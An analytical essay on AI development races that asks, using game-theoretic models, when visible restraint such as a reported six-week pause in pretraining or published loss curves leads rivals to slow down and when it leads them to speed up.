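# When Making AI Restraint Observable Stabilizes a Race and When It Destabilizes One

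## What it means to make restraint visible in a race

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to build the most capable systems. Any of them can choose to go more slowly than it could, for instance because it doubts that it can control the next system, and can let its rivals see this. The rivals may then slow down too, or use the opening to catch up. Arms control scholars have long puzzled over the same choice among armed states.

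Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a recent example. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive published an essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage reposted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's aims fit what its makers intend. No incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei might extend it if progress by January did not satisfy him. He explained that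 six weeks was a real sacrifice because "US frontier AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months.

To understand what Anthropic delayed, it helps to know how developers build a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of it. In the next, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills this later stage teaches. Both stages use compute, meaning chips, data centers and electricity.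 Developers measure the compute used to train a model in training operations, the individual arithmetic steps of the training run. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. Recursive self-improvement is the industry's term for AI helping to build its own successors. Amodei (2026), in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, named recursive self-improvement as the main reason progress had been much faster since roughly that summer.

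Anthropic delayed only pretraining. A company that does this can still apply reinforcement learning to models it has already pretrained and use them for research. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and moved its compute to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't easily distinguish that routine shift from a deliberate delay, because the two look alike from outside the company.

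### Conduct, position and method

An announcement like this one can reveal conduct, position and method, and a rival has reason to react differently to each.

Conduct is whether a party is actually holding back. Anthropic's announcement was chiefly about this. The same news could affect two competitors who believe it in different ways. One would gladly spend six weeks on its own security but fears being the only company that does, and the news removes some of that fear. The other has been waiting for a chance to take the lead. If it is three months behind and the leader really stands still for six weeks, it could close about half the gap.

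Position is how capable a party is. Amodei's "few months" revealed this only roughly, but OpenAI had revealed more eight days earlier, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. He conceded that "it gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within two days, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) had calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with his own company's curve, which he meant as a contribution to shared limits. But the headline in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), was about three powerful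 internal models that Anthropic had not released. Whether or not anyone is holding back, a competitor who learns that it is further behind than it thought may give up or sprint, and a leader who learns that its lead is thin may skimp on testing.

Method is the data, training recipes and code that got a party where it is. The rival's attitude hardly matters here, because a company that copies a better technique speeds up even if it is friendly and reassured. Economists call this spread of knowledge from leaders to followers diffusion. The announcement of the delay revealed almost nothing about method. A hint came with the loss curve a few days later, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, as 机器之心 reported, that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that people tended to overestimate the figure. This doesn't explain how to train such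 a model, but a competitor can conclude from it that the gains did not come from sheer quantity of compute, and can look elsewhere for their source.

Much of the practical problem is separating evidence of restraint from evidence of capability. An outside inspector could confirm that a company has not begun a training run, and could do so without publishing how good its last model was or how the company made it. Amodei's September essay proposes something similar, with "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who would have employee-like access inside an AI company and check that it keeps its commitments. A published loss curve, by contrast, indicates how capable the company's model is but not whether the company is trying to slow down.

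### Restraint, observability and the response of rivals

Restraint means choosing to develop or deploy AI more slowly, or less far, than one could. A company that goes slowly because it is short of chips is not showing restraint, so outsiders who see only a company's pace have to guess whether it was a choice.

Observability is how well, how soon and by whom a party's conduct or capability can be seen. Anthropic's delay could be seen soon and by anyone, since it was public within a month of its start, but not well, because the only evidence for it was the word of the company's chief executive.

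The leader is the company or country with the more capable AI, and the follower is the one trying to catch up. The capability gap is the distance between them at a given date. What rivals see stabilizes the race if it leads them to hold back or keep up their safety work, and destabilizes it if it leads them to speed up or cut safety. Both terms depend on what the rivals do, regardless of what the disclosing party hoped for, so a single announcement can stabilize one rivalry and destabilize another.

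In 2026 these questions became practical. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research; Semafor reported one executive's view that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Then in July employees of the frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacked the tools to deliberately set the pace of the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. John Schulman,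 chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. The statement was already a small example of observability, since worried people at one company could now see how many at the others shared the worry. "Pacing" became the companies' word for deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. When the first temporary pauses came, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

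### The security dilemma

The pressure that the employees described resembles what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, a term that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces to Herz in 1950. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, whether it wants that or not. The others respond, and all of them can end up worse off even if none is aggressive. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size inevitably threatened any country with a coast or colonies. In Jervis's view, fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly, and this affects how much visibility can help. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before it chooses, but where one betrayal would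 be fatal, seeing it happen may not help. Jervis thought that inspection could ease the dilemma when each side is ready to cooperate provided that it expects the other to, though he added that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee the other side's intentions in later years.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory makes that proviso precise. A leader and a follower must each decide, once, whether to restrain themselves or race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause agreement between two countries, gives illustrative payoffs for this game. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and higher is better.

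| Prisoner's dilemma | Follower restrains itself | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader restrains itself | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers come from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control over the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally if both race or both pause. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy everything of value, and its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race.

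If both countries hold back, each has a 90 percent chance of surviving with half the control and bears the cost of pausing, so its payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If only one races, the chance of survival falls to 80 percent for both. The racing country bears a higher cost but takes all the control, so it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The other bears the cost of pausing and has no control, so it gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both race, they share control equally but face the highest risk and the full cost, so each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

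Gan admits to having no evidence for the values of survival and control, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as the four payoffs keep this order. Racing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 against a restrained rival, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 against a racing one. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 2.5 each. In Jervis's terms, the offensive incentive is the 0.7 gained by exploiting a restrained rival, and the defensive incentive is the 0.4 saved by not being exploited.

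People who reason about a race can also overlook the possibility that both sides hold back. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did, and concluded in favor of building. He never mentioned that neither side might build.

Now change one number. Let racing against a restrained rival pay 2.0 instead of 3.2.

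| Trust dilemma | Follower restrains itself | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader restrains itself | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 2.0 |
| Leader races | 2.0, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The 2.0 is an illustration and does not come from Gan. Gan's formula produces it if control is worth only 2.5, rather than 4, to a country that wins alone (0.8 × (1 + 2.5) − 0.8 = 2.0), perhaps because the loser resists or the winner cannot fully command what it has built. The other three payoffs are unchanged. Mutual restraint, at 2.5, is now the best result for either side. The offensive incentive is gone, because racing against a restrained rival yields 0.5 less than restraint. The defensive incentive is as strong as before, because restraint against a racing rival still yields 0.6, compared with 1.0 for racing.

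This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit. It has two equilibria, because neither side gains by changing course alone when both are holding back or when both are racing. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If one side believes the other will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 2.5*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) from restraint and 2.0*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better when *p* exceeds 4/9, or about 44 percent. Credible evidence that one side is holding back can raise a doubtful rival's estimate above that threshold.

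In the prisoner's dilemma there is no such line. The advantage of racing over restraint is 0.4 + 0.3*p*, which is always positive and grows with *p*, so the surer a rival is that the other side will hold back, the more it stands to gain by racing. In a single round, visible restraint therefore only strengthens the incentive to race, though Jervis points out that the logic changes if the parties meet repeatedly.

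*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that each state should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Gan assumes the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma. They differ on how much a lone winner can expect to gain. In Gan's example, the lone winner faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and otherwise gets the whole prize. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher, or the prize much harder to keep, will put the payoff below 2.5. Two rivals can easily disagree about this. If the leader believes it is in a trust dilemma but the follower has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the follower will race even if it can clearly see the leader's restraint, and a leader who understands that will race too.

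## Theory: when a rival answers visible restraint with restraint

In a single round, a follower with prisoner's dilemma payoffs races even with perfect proof that the leader is holding back. In the trust dilemma, evidence of restraint can change the follower's choice if it raises the follower's estimate of the probability that the leader is holding back above the 44 percent threshold.

That threshold depends on how much the follower loses from each of two possible mistakes. If it trusts a leader that is racing, it gets 0.6 instead of 1.0, a loss of 0.4. If it races against a leader that is holding back, it gets 2.0 instead of 2.5, a loss of 0.5. In any trust dilemma, the threshold is the loss from misplaced trust divided by the sum of the two losses, here 0.4/0.9, or about 44 percent. Evidence of restraint therefore matters most to a rival whose estimate is slightly below its threshold. A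 follower that sees a 40 percent chance of restraint may need only a hint to stop racing, while one that sees a 5 percent chance will keep racing despite a good deal of reassuring news.

If the leader could move first, visibly and irreversibly, the trust dilemma would disappear, because the follower would compare 2.5 with 2.0 and hold back. But a developer can easily reverse a pause. Anthropic could have started its postponed training run on any day of the six weeks, so even a rival that was certain of the pause had to guess what Anthropic would do next.

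### Which game AI rivals are playing

Analysts disagree about which of the two games describes AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The winner receives *A* and the loser a smaller amount *B*. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount *c*, which represents catastrophe.

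Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the speed gain. If the speed gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma. The payoffs also imply a trust threshold, though the RAND report does not derive one: a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than the speed gain divided by *c*. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and a cautious country beats an accelerating one a quarter of the time. The speed gain is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If *c*, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1, both countries race. If *c* is 4, the trust threshold is 50 percent, and if *c* is 20, it is 10 percent.

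*The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing to build superintelligence is very dangerous for the state that does it, and that the case for racing itself implies this. That case assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower even nuclear-armed states. If that is true, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds, a system that escaped its makers' control would threaten the state that built it, and the few people in command of it could overthrow their own government. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. (The printed table swaps the last two, which would contradict the paper's own definition of a trust dilemma.) With these payoffs, each state needs to be only about 11 percent sure that the other will hold back, so the paper argues that verification could be far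 from perfect and still be good enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the answer depend on how much states fear losing control. In its model, each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, it causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. A pausing state moves more slowly, but if it wins, it does so safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with low technological uncertainty, the model's formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each does better to pause even if the other races. In between, they face a trust dilemma, in which each does better to pause only if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence required falls quickly as the stakes rise, from about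 79 percent when catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good to about 20 percent when it is five times as bad.

Unequal states can end up in what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, where the leader pauses and the follower races. A leader that would win an even race 95 percent of the time still has an 81 percent chance if it pauses and the follower does not, so it prefers to pause, which is safer. The follower can raise its chance from 5 to 19 percent by racing against the paused leader, and it will do so unless it thinks catastrophe is at least 3.9 times as bad as victory is good.

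The three models share the same logic but differ in their assumptions about danger, which one can test by changing the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma table one at a time. Gan assumes that a lone racer runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If only that risk rises, the game becomes a trust dilemma at 34 percent. That threshold is more than twice the figure Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster. On Gan's valuation, moderately worried governments would therefore still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

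That valuation is odd, however, because it makes control of the future worth four times as much as survival. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that states care about survival above all. If survival is worth between 3 and 8 instead of 1, Gan's formulas produce a game of chicken rather than a trust dilemma, so each side wants to do the opposite of the other. At a value of 5, for instance, a country whose rival holds back gets 6.4 by racing and 6.1 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 3.4 by racing and 3.8 by holding back. Visible restraint is harmful in a game of chicken, because a follower that is sure the leader will hold back does best to race. Restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does only if survival is worth more than 8.

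The reason is that the models add up the danger differently. In Gan's figures, one racing country adds 10 percentage points of risk and a second adds another 20, so a country facing a racing rival can still prevent a great deal of harm by staying out. In the RAND model, a single accelerating country causes all the harm, so holding back once a rival has accelerated prevents none of it. Abraham and colleagues accordingly dismiss chicken as unrealistic, but they list this assumption about harm among those that later work might change. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of the danger one project creates alone, and none of these models provides evidence on that. If a single reckless project is enough to lose control of AI, rivals who fear that outcome are probably in a trust dilemma, but if most of the danger comes from two projects pushing each other to skip tests, visible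 restraint could let the other side win the race.

Some rivals may prefer a race to mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players earn 2 points each per round if both cut safety and 1 each if both take care. On these payoffs alone, both prefer the race, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 points each, while two careless players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Care is better for both only if the risk of disaster is more than about 13 percent, so a company that thinks the risk is lower would not want mutual restraint even if someone could guarantee it.

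Roussel and colleagues believe that opinion is moving toward restraint. They cite expert statements, the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI endangers humanity. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but the model's result depends on how the officials who would decide on a moratorium weigh catastrophe against losing to a rival, which the evidence does not show.

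Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that the level of danger decides the outcome, in a model where two firms can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than a firm can race. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are possible in the middle range, and pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not when the danger is high. For example, if a joint race would make each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year, and safety advances at half of racing speed, joint pacing is worth more to both firms once the effective risk of disaster exceeds 5 percent a year. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so any concern for the rest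 of society would strengthen the case for pacing.

Their pacing equilibrium also makes a rival's response harder to interpret. The leader advances to a certain distance beyond safety and then waits, while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The two stop together only when they are level. A follower that keeps going after the leader has paused may therefore be cooperating, although from outside it looks like exploitation.

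### Repeated play and hidden cheating

Developers can revise their pace with every model, so a party that exploits restraint today may face retaliation later. Suppose that the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table arrive in every period, and that each side follows the grim trigger rule, holding back until it discovers that the other has cheated and then racing permanently. Let *d* be the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. With *d* = 0.9, a payoff next period is worth nine tenths of the same payoff now.

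A party that cheats without discovery for *k* periods gets 3.2 in each of them and 1.0 in every period afterward, while an honest party gets 2.5 throughout. The first *k* periods carry a share 1 − *d^k* of the total weight, so cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *d^k*) + 1.0*d^k* per period on average. Restraint holds if 2.5 is at least as much, which means that

*d^k* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.318.

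With *d* = 0.9, the parties must find cheating within ten periods, because ten hidden periods satisfy the condition (0.9^10 is 0.349) and eleven do not (0.314). With *d* = 0.8 they must find it within five, and with *d* = 0.5 within one. Better detection can thus make visible restraint worth returning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though it would be useless in a single round.

The weight on the future depends on patience and on the chance that the game continues. In the repeated version of the RAND model, each round carries a fixed chance that one country builds the decisive system, after which nobody can punish anybody. If the rounds bring no other income, the model's payoffs fit the formula above, with *d* as the chance that the race continues for another round and 1 − *c*/(speed gain) in place of 0.318. A speed gain of 2 and a catastrophe cost of 1 lead to a race in the one-shot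 game. In the repeated game, if the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in each round, the same values allow restraint to survive as long as cheating is detected within six rounds. If the chance is 20 percent, the limit is three rounds. Rivals who believe the finish is near therefore need faster detection to keep the same agreement, and in 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

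Restraint is even harder to sustain when both sides know the end date. No one can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides race in it. Since they will race in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before. The same logic applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start. Abraham and colleagues note that cooperation can last only if the rounds go on forever or the rivals do not know how many there will be.

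The threat to resume racing must also be believable. A government that catches its rival cheating could decide that a full race is too dangerous and stay paused. In Gan's example, restarting recovers control worth 1.2 on average, and the added expense and risk come to 0.8, so the wronged country would carry out the threat. If it cared much more about survival, it would stay paused, and a rival that understood this could cheat without fear of a renewed race. Even when the threat works, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because good detection lets parties hold back if they expect restraint of each other but doesn't create that expectation.

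Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion about secrecy. In an extension of their model, a firm's internal progress becomes visible and starts to earn profits and create risk only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. This delay corresponds to *k*, and an AI company lengthens it whenever it keeps a powerful model to itself.

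### False alarms

So far we have assumed that rivals detect cheating late but without error. Real evidence is ambiguous, because a sudden jump in a company's results could come from a secret training run or from a better technique applied to an existing model.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in cartels. The members agree to limit output to keep the price high, but they can observe only the market price, not one another's output, and the price also falls when demand is weak. In the model, a price below an agreed level sets off a period of full competition, after which the members return to the agreement. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, and everybody knows it, yet price wars still break out whenever demand drops far enough. If the members let a low price go unpunished because nobody cheats, cheating would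 become safe and would soon begin.

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table show how much such mistakes lower the average payoff. Let *d* be 0.9, and suppose that monitoring raises an alarm in half of the periods in which someone cheats and in 5 percent of those in which no one does. If both sides race forever after the first alarm, honest parties average 2.03 per period instead of 2.5. If they race for only one period after each alarm, a side still gains by cheating. Two periods are enough to deter cheating, and honest parties then average 2.38. Rivals who expect false alarms therefore do better with a limited response that they both understand in advance than with a permanent end to the agreement.

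More accurate monitoring improves this further. If alarms catch 90 percent of cheating and go off in only 1 percent of honest periods, one period of racing is enough to deter cheating, and the average rises to 2.49. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved more generally that when all players see the same signal, making it more accurate can only enlarge the set of outcomes they can sustain. This is because players can always recreate the less accurate signal. In this example, they could draw lots in public to ignore about 45 percent of the accurate system's alarms and invent one in about 4 percent of quiet periods, which would leave them as badly informed as before.

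This is a strong argument for openness about conduct, but it has limits. Kandori's theorem is about which outcomes players can sustain, and they may still end up racing. It also assumes that payoffs stay fixed as the signal improves. An inspection that reveals how far ahead a company is, or how it trained its model, changes what its rival stands to gain from racing, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

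### When each side sees a different signal

Two governments with their own intelligence services, or two companies that hear different rumors, do not share a signal. Suppose each side's monitoring system independently gives a false alarm in 5 percent of periods when both sides keep the agreement. At least one side then sees an alarm in almost 10 percent of those periods, but in 38 out of 39 of those cases the other side sees none. If the alarmed side starts to race, the other does not know that it is being punished. It sees a rival that has broken the agreement without cause, and responds by racing too.

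The alarmed side can foresee this. If it expected its rival to be honest, it has good reason to think the alarm was false and to keep quiet to avoid a pointless race. But if both sides reason this way, neither punishes anything and cheating becomes attractive again. Each may also hesitate to trust the other because it doubts what the other has seen. So even accurate private evidence can do little to support restraint.

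It helps to turn private evidence into shared evidence. The two sides can exchange observations, but each has to worry that the other will invent an alarm as an excuse to race. A joint inspector who reports the same finding to both at the same time avoids most of this problem, because each side knows what the other has heard. Abraham and colleagues similarly conclude that the United States and China could cooperate only if they had ways to establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. By this reasoning, a modest public audit may support restraint better than excellent secret intelligence.

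### Costly signals and small steps

A follower may see the leader's restraint clearly and still not know the reason for it. The leader may be trustworthy, with trust dilemma payoffs, and want mutual restraint. Or it may be exploitative, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and be waiting for its rival to relax. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed how a trustworthy state can reveal itself through costly signals, acts that an exploitative state would not find worth imitating.

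Kydd's model has two rounds, so a state's conduct in the first can shape what its rival believes in the second. To apply this to the two payoff tables, let a share *x* of the stakes depend on round one and the rest on round two. The follower holds back in round one, and does so again in round two only if the leader also held back in round one. An exploitative leader that races at once gains 0.7 on the share *x*. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it gives up that gain but can race against an unsuspecting follower in round two, where it gets 3.2 instead of 1.0 on the remaining share. Pretending is better as long as 2.2(1 − *x*) exceeds 0.7*x*, or until *x* reaches about 76 percent. Both kinds of leader would therefore make any early show of restraint that commits less than three quarters of the stakes, so the follower learns nothing from it.

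A leader could convince the follower by committing 80 percent, but the follower might be racing too. In the tables, the leader then loses only 0.4, because a restrained party gets 0.6 instead of 1.0. Suppose the loss were 4.0, because the loser never recovers. Even a trustworthy leader would then have to be about 81 percent sure that the follower would hold back in round one before it committed 80 percent. A leader that sure of its rival has less need to reassure it. Where one betrayal could be decisive, a prudent party is least willing to risk the restraint that would convince a suspicious rival.

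In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to divide up the risk, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side declares that it wants to reduce tension and then takes a series of small steps on its own. It announces each step beforehand, invites the other side to respond with a step of its own choosing, and carries out its plan on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything. The other side must be able to check each step. The first side continues for a while even without an answer, and takes larger steps if its rival reciprocates. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to retaliate, so that no single concession leaves it defenseless.

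Small steps require little sacrifice, so the objection about imitation applies to each of them. Osgood's answer is to take many of them. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a leader is trustworthy and needs that estimate to reach about 44 percent before it will hold back. A trustworthy leader always takes the next step, while an exploitative one takes it with a 70 percent chance each time, perhaps because it grows impatient. The follower's estimate rises to 38 percent after one step and 47 percent after two, which is enough. If the exploitative leader would take each step with a 95 percent chance, the follower needs to see thirteen. If it would take every step anyway, repetition doesn't help. A pause in pretraining that coincides with a routine shift of compute to the next stage has this problem, since a company with no interest in restraint would have made the same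 move.

### Making a commitment believable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine which kinds of cost can make a promise credible. They address a narrower subject than slowing down, namely how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival, so that those states would not attack to prevent it from gaining one.

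The game has three steps. First, the leading state is randomly made either restrained or aggressive. Only it knows which, and it chooses how costly a signal to send. Second, its rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*. Third, if there is no war, the leading state acquires its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it would gain an aggressive state *V* and a restrained state nothing, and would hurt the rival more than war.

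Spending money up front, with no refund, cannot show a rival that a state is restrained, because an aggressive state would spend any amount that a restrained one would. A restrained state will spend up to *c*, the cost of a war, to avoid fighting. An aggressive state will spend up to *c* + *V*, because it also gains *V* by exploiting its advantage later. If war costs 3 and exploitation brings 10, the restrained state will spend up to 3 and the aggressive one up to 13.

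A public vow, or a deposit that the state loses if it breaks its word, works differently because the penalty depends on later conduct. It can remove the temptation itself if the penalty is at least as large as *V*. Both kinds of state then send the signal, so the rival still can't tell which kind it is dealing with, but it no longer needs to know because neither kind exploits the advantage.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise spare it the cost? | Can it make the promise credible? |
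|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public vow | Later | Yes | Yes, if the penalty is at least the gain from exploitation |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent at once | At once | No | No |
| Installment cost, such as continuing upkeep | Later | No | No |
| Reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit | At once | Yes, through the refund | Yes, if the deposit is at least the gain from exploitation |

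A training pause has something of both. The revenue that a company loses during the pause is a sunk cost, and a company planning a later sprint would lose it too. How much the lost time matters depends on the company's aims. A company that mainly wants a decisive lead gives up more by standing still, and Kydd's mechanism relies on differences of that sort. Neither loss binds the company once the pause is over. To bind itself, the company would need something like the arrangement that Patell and Guest suggest for states, in which the United States would place many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control. The United States could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

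Even a large deposit may be too small. Patell and Guest point out that powerful AI could make a country so rich that a sum that seems enormous today would hardly matter to it later. Intentions can also change, through an election or the experience of power. In their model, a rival that believes a restrained state's signal still attacks if the chance that the state will turn aggressive is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being exploited. If the loss from war is 3 and the loss from exploitation is 30, the rival attacks when that chance exceeds 10 percent. By the same calculation, a rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get one, needs much less reassurance.

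A promise of restraint can also reveal capability. Patell and Guest consider having the Pentagon revise its directive on autonomous weapons, or promise to use secret AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. Either measure could calm an adversary that fears American intentions. But the adversary may also wonder why the Pentagon suddenly needs such a rule, conclude that new AI weapons are close, and speed up its own program.

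## Theory: how a revealed capability gap changes the urge to race

An adversary that takes a rival's promise of restraint as a sign of new AI weapons learns something about its own position in the race. Its reaction may depend on whether it concludes that it can still catch the leader. Several models isolate this effect by holding the rivals' aims fixed and changing only what they know about each other's capability.

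### When the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a level of 0.75 causes a disaster one time in four.

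A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams choose their safety levels once, without seeing one another's choices.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which differ by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which is true when *s* is at most Δ/*e*. In equilibrium the leader therefore chooses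 Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is larger than *e*.

Suppose *e* is 0.8. With a wide gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.18 it would get by losing. With a narrow gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the risk is about 88 percent. The follower is equally hostile in both cases, but when it is this close, the leader can take very few precautions without being overtaken.

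Armstrong and colleagues compare this public case with two others. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. A strong team expects to win anyway and can be careful, while a weak one has to take risks. With two teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. In the third case, no team knows even its own capability, so all *n* teams choose the same safety level, µ/(*en*), again up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

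With *e* = 0.8 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own capability | 27% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 35% | 60% |

More information can lower or raise the danger. A leader with a capability of 1.5 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.83, and the risk is 17 percent whoever its rival is. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities and the rival's is 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety, and the risk falls to zero. If the rival's is 1.4, the risk rises to 88 percent.

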